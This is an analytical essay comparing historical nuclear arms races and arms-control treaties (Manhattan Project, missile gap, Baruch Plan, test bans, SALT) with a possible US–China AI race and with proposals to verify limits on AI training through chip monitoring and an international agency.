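The premises depend on one another, as a simple calculation shows. Let q be the probability that the rival is racing, and g the amount by which racing raises a country's chance of winning if so. Let S be the difference in value between winning and losing, r the extra probability of catastrophe that haste brings, and C the cost of that catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile when

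q × g × S > r × C

Suppose racing raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 5. If the rival is certainly racing, then racing is worthwhile only if S is more than a sixth of C. If there is an even chance that the rival is racing, S has to be more than a third of C. If the chance is one in ten, losing the race has to be worse than the catastrophe. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a country's sprint may persuade its rival to start one, which favours caution.

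### The race against Germany

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered fission the previous December, so the fear was reasonable. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941.

Germany decided against a large atomic bomb programme in June 1942. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, gives two practical reasons. The physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. He also cites Heisenberg's uncertainty about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but the practical reasons were probably enough to decide the matter. A small German group kept working towards a reactor until 1945 but never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

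Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, so the United States spent nearly all of the project's $2 billion after its supposed rival had dropped out. Belfield concludes that the project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. In its peak year it cost 0.4 per cent of national income, a sum Congress might not have paid in peacetime. The figure of a decade is a guess, however, because physicists in several countries already understood that a bomb might work, and a government could have decided to build one soon after the war.

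A reader of Belfield's essay objected that it relied on hindsight. In 1941 nobody in Washington knew what Germany would decide, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible (an enormous S in the formula) that even a modest chance of one justified the work. Belfield agrees that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", but he thinks better intelligence in 1942 or 1943 would have been very valuable.

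That intelligence arrived, but late. British officers concluded by January 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. In November 1944, an American mission that followed the armies into Strasbourg found papers showing how little the German physicists had achieved. The project didn't slow down. Robert Oppenheimer later recalled that his laboratory had never worked harder than in the weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

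### Rotblat and the Franck report

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project to deter a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany would not build one, he resigned, and he is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whose memoir Belfield draws on, writes that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

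Secrecy doesn't fully explain why the others stayed, because they could have known what Rotblat knew, as another reader of the essay points out. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that many had wanted to see whether the bomb would work, others had hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some had feared for their careers. Each scientist would have had to stop on his own initiative and give up years of work, since the project had no gate at which anyone had to ask whether the original reason for the work still held.

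Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory tried to reopen the question of how the United States should use the bomb. Their committee, chaired by James Franck, reported in June 1945 that America could not keep its monopoly and that other countries might overcome its head start in three or four years. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent an arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

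Franck took the report to Washington. Days later a panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, Szilard and about seventy others signed a petition to President Truman, which apparently did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. The panel may have been right about a demonstration, but the Franck committee's forecast was also good, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

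The episode counts heavily against the fourth premise, because people who help to win a race may have little say in what the winner does. The scientists built the bomb to stop Hitler from using one, but the government used it against Japan, which had no serious bomb programme.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviets had successfully tested one in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. The Gaither Report, written by a panel of experts, then warned President Eisenhower about Soviet missiles. The air force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

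Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, later recalled that a secret 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, compared with about forty American ones. A declassified estimate from September 1961 gives a higher figure of 10 to 25 launchers, but it also shows that the missile gap had never existed. The main new evidence came from spy satellites, which had begun photographing Soviet territory the year before.

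Soviet policy was partly to blame for the mistake, since Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans also failed to listen to their own army and navy, which had made lower estimates than the air force. Belfield thinks the panic brought forward the build-up of missiles by about five years. That may overstate its effect, since Eisenhower had given the missile programme top priority in 1955, two years before the Gaither Report. The build-up continued after the Americans learned the truth, and by 1967 the United States had a thousand of its newest land-based missiles.

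### How common are imaginary races?

Two cases that Belfield chose for their moral can't show how often countries race against nobody. A commenter made this criticism, and he accepted it. He had wanted to give readers a cautionary tale to remember. His shorter examples point in both directions:

| Belief | What the rival was doing |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers by the mid-1950s | It had about 30 of its main new type in 1956 and built only 93 in all |
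| The United States would cheat on the 1972 ban on biological weapons | It had already ended its programme |
| The Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb | It needed four years after the war |

The Soviet Union made the second mistake, which contributed to the largest biological weapons programme in history. The third shows that governments can also underestimate a rival. The safest conclusion is that governments often misjudge their rivals, so it is worth spending a great deal to find out what a rival is doing.

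### Is China racing?

Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies want to close the gap with American models and are working on recursive self-improvement. But he thinks they believe its takeoff is far away because they have less computing power, and that officials care more about supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. If he is right, China is in a commercial race, but not the kind of sprint to superintelligence that the 2024 commission wanted America to run.

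Governments could partly check this. Belfield suggests watching for top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, as American physicists did during the war, and tracking computing and state spending.

The second premise is also weaker than officials suggest. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. America was the only country with the bomb between 1945 and 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union took control of much of eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. America had only about fifty bombs in 1948, so a large lead in superintelligence might be worth more than the nuclear monopoly was, but American companies currently lead by a matter of months.

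That lead may also be easier to keep than proponents of the race argument assume. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work. Chinese companies train on the output of American models and copy methods that have already succeeded, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants superintelligence banned until people can build it safely, are more pessimistic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up about six months after an American pause. The disagreement is about how much China's progress depends on American work.

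### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to end the nuclear race came while only the United States had the bomb. In March 1946 a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific thinker, wrote a plan for a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department. They doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and inspectors can't tell what its owners intend.

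The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant in national hands would then be an obvious violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would still need time to make bombs, giving other countries time to react.

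Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a modified version to the United Nations that June. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. Once the system was working, and not before, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones first.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. In the early stages it would have had to open its mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs, and Americans would still have known how to make bombs after giving them up. In 1946 the United States could usually count on a majority at the United Nations, so losing the veto would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment by its opponents. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

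Even a better offer might have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already supplied much of the design. Belfield cites historians who blame both Stalin's distrust and a lack of American interest. The evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

### Stopping tests

Governments then tried to limit one visible activity, nuclear testing. In the summer of 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and outlined a worldwide network of about 170 control posts to detect tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn while diplomats negotiated. Nobody built the network, so each country relied on its own instruments.

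The moratorium did not limit the production of weapons. The American arsenal grew from about 7,000 warheads at the end of 1958 to about 22,000 three years later. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no warning and carried out more than fifty tests in just over two months, including the largest ever. At least in the number of tests, this burst is a better example of overhang than most that Heninger found. It shows how much a party can prepare during a halt that forbids only the final step.

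The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was narrower and lasted longer. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries could check for such tests without sending inspectors into each other's territory, because aircraft could collect radioactive debris, microphones and underwater sensors could pick up the explosion, and satellites could look for the flash.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Seismographs could detect many of these tests from a distance, contrary to what Sinha writes, but could not reliably tell the smaller ones from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Leaving those tests out made an agreement possible, and fallout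 declined. But the United States went on to conduct roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before, nearly all underground.

### Counting missiles

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced their first agreements in May 1972. A treaty limited missile defences, and a five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes in submarines). Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and watch its submarines being built, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. A joint commission dealt with complaints.

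A satellite could not see how many warheads were inside a missile, and the agreement did not limit them. The United States fitted 550 missiles on land with three warheads each and 496 in submarines with about ten. These 1,046 launchers could carry

(550 × 3) + (496 × 10) = 6,610 warheads

A second agreement, signed in 1979, partly solved this problem. Neither side could see how many warheads a given missile carried, so if either had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. The US Senate never ratified the agreement, though both countries broadly kept to its limits for some years.

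### A speed limit on AI

In September, Amodei proposed negotiating with China on four levels of increasing difficulty, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. According to Infobae, he compared the third level, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to the SALT treaties and called it "just at the edge of the possible".

The comparison works well politically, since two hostile powers accepted limits on weapons that each considered vital. It is much weaker on verification. Sinha points out that a satellite can count missiles, but nothing outside a data centre shows how quickly AI is improving. Anthropic had made a similar point in June, writing that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead (quoted in Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). It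 also noted that inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had depended on decades of work and trust, and that there isn't time for this with AI.

A speed limit on AI development resembles a test ban more than it resembles SALT. Nuclear tests let designers move on to the next weapon, so a ban on tests would delay that weapon, much as a waiting period would delay the next AI model. The closest parallel is the underground test, which, like a training run, was hidden from view and could be mistaken for something harmless.

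| What a limit would count | Can outsiders detect it? | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes, from debris, sound and light | Underground tests and arsenals |
| Missile silos | Yes, by satellite | Warheads per missile, accuracy |
| Large groups of AI chips | Often, from the building and its power supply | Ability gained from each chip |
| Training runs | Rarely, without access to the chips | Better methods, uses of existing models |
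| Speed of self-improvement | No | Depends on the measure chosen |

Even a limit that everybody could verify might be too loose to help. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. SALT had the same weakness, because it froze launchers at numbers already high enough to destroy both countries.

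### Monitoring chips

Since outsiders can't see training, most detailed proposals start by controlling the chips. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Intelligence agencies would find existing chips, factories would report new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings.

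The limit of 16 chips is stricter than it may look. If each does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, all 16 together do 1.6 × 10¹⁶, and they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years, to complete a forbidden run. A cheat with a hundred hidden groups could finish in about a week, but only after linking them without being noticed. Like the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the rule makes possession of a large unmonitored facility the violation, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove what it was for.

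Better training methods are the AI counterpart of multiple warheads. If researchers every year doubled what they could get from each calculation, after five years a permitted training run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve as much as one of 3.2 × 10²⁵ does now. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better methods too. That would close the gap SALT left open, but it is the hardest part of their plan to check. A useful idea can fit in a notebook, and a government that suspected a secret team would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers.

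### An atomic energy agency for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of AI and check national rules on training the largest models. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Auditors might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply could mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating.

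Belfield reasonably thinks that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because fewer companies are involved in making them. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He admits that the scheme would be much less useful if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less computing.

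The International Atomic Energy Agency has a clearer unit to count, since it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Its inspectors check a country's records against its actual stocks. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s beside the nuclear sites that inspectors were visiting. Inspectors afterwards gained wider powers to look for undeclared activities. An AI agency would face the problem of undeclared activity from the start, because companies have already sold millions of chips and no international register records where they went.

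The reward for joining is also weakest for China, the country that matters most. America already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which is developing its own. Access to chips could persuade China to accept inspections only if America were willing to relax those restrictions.

### China's response and the Soviet refusal

China's response to Amodei in September recalls the Soviet response to Baruch, because in both cases the country that was behind suspected that the rules would keep it behind. The chip controls Amodei wanted would also cover chip-making equipment, smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Global Times replied that American companies wanted to preserve their dominance and shut China out of global rule-making. Chen Yixin, the security minister, complained that some countries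 used talk of national security to restrict others' access to technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*.

On this point Amodei offered less than Baruch, who promised that America would eventually give up its bombs. Amodei's second essay still described his plan as seeking cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Chinese officials have sound reasons to dislike an arrangement designed to preserve America's lead, though Amodei may also have sound reasons for protecting it.

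A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which Sinha summarises, describes this as a game between two countries. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Raising the laggard's estimate of the harm from a catastrophe eliminates this outcome in the model, but cutting the laggard's chip supply doesn't. The model can't prove how China would behave, but it suggests that sharing evidence of dangerous AI behaviour with Beijing could do more for an agreement than another export control.

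The comparison with 1946 fails in other ways. Baruch presented an official American plan, whereas Amodei runs a company and the American president had rejected his idea. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, while China has models close to the best. The American and Chinese governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which is more than Baruch and Gromyko achieved. The plan by Scher and colleagues avoids the quarrel over the veto by making America and China the first members of the council that runs the agreement.

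Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, would rather base cooperation on what both sides could lose. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* cites SALT as an example of talks based on shared vulnerability. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other no matter who struck first, and neither expected to win the arms race. That helps explain why SALT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. Chan finds that Chinese leaders don't expect an AI crisis soon, so China and America are not in the same position with AI.

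Some observers think only a disaster will change that. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and came away doubting there would be a treaty. In Shapira's interview, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says the Senate would have to ratify one, and that nobody yet has the technology to verify that China has stopped.

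The Senate is less of an obstacle than he suggests. Congress approved the 1972 agreement on launchers, which was not a treaty, by ordinary majorities in both houses. The 1958 moratorium needed no vote. His point about verification is stronger, and the history of the test ban supports it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and the following July their negotiators finished the treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks. They could work that fast because experts had spent five years studying which explosions instruments could detect.
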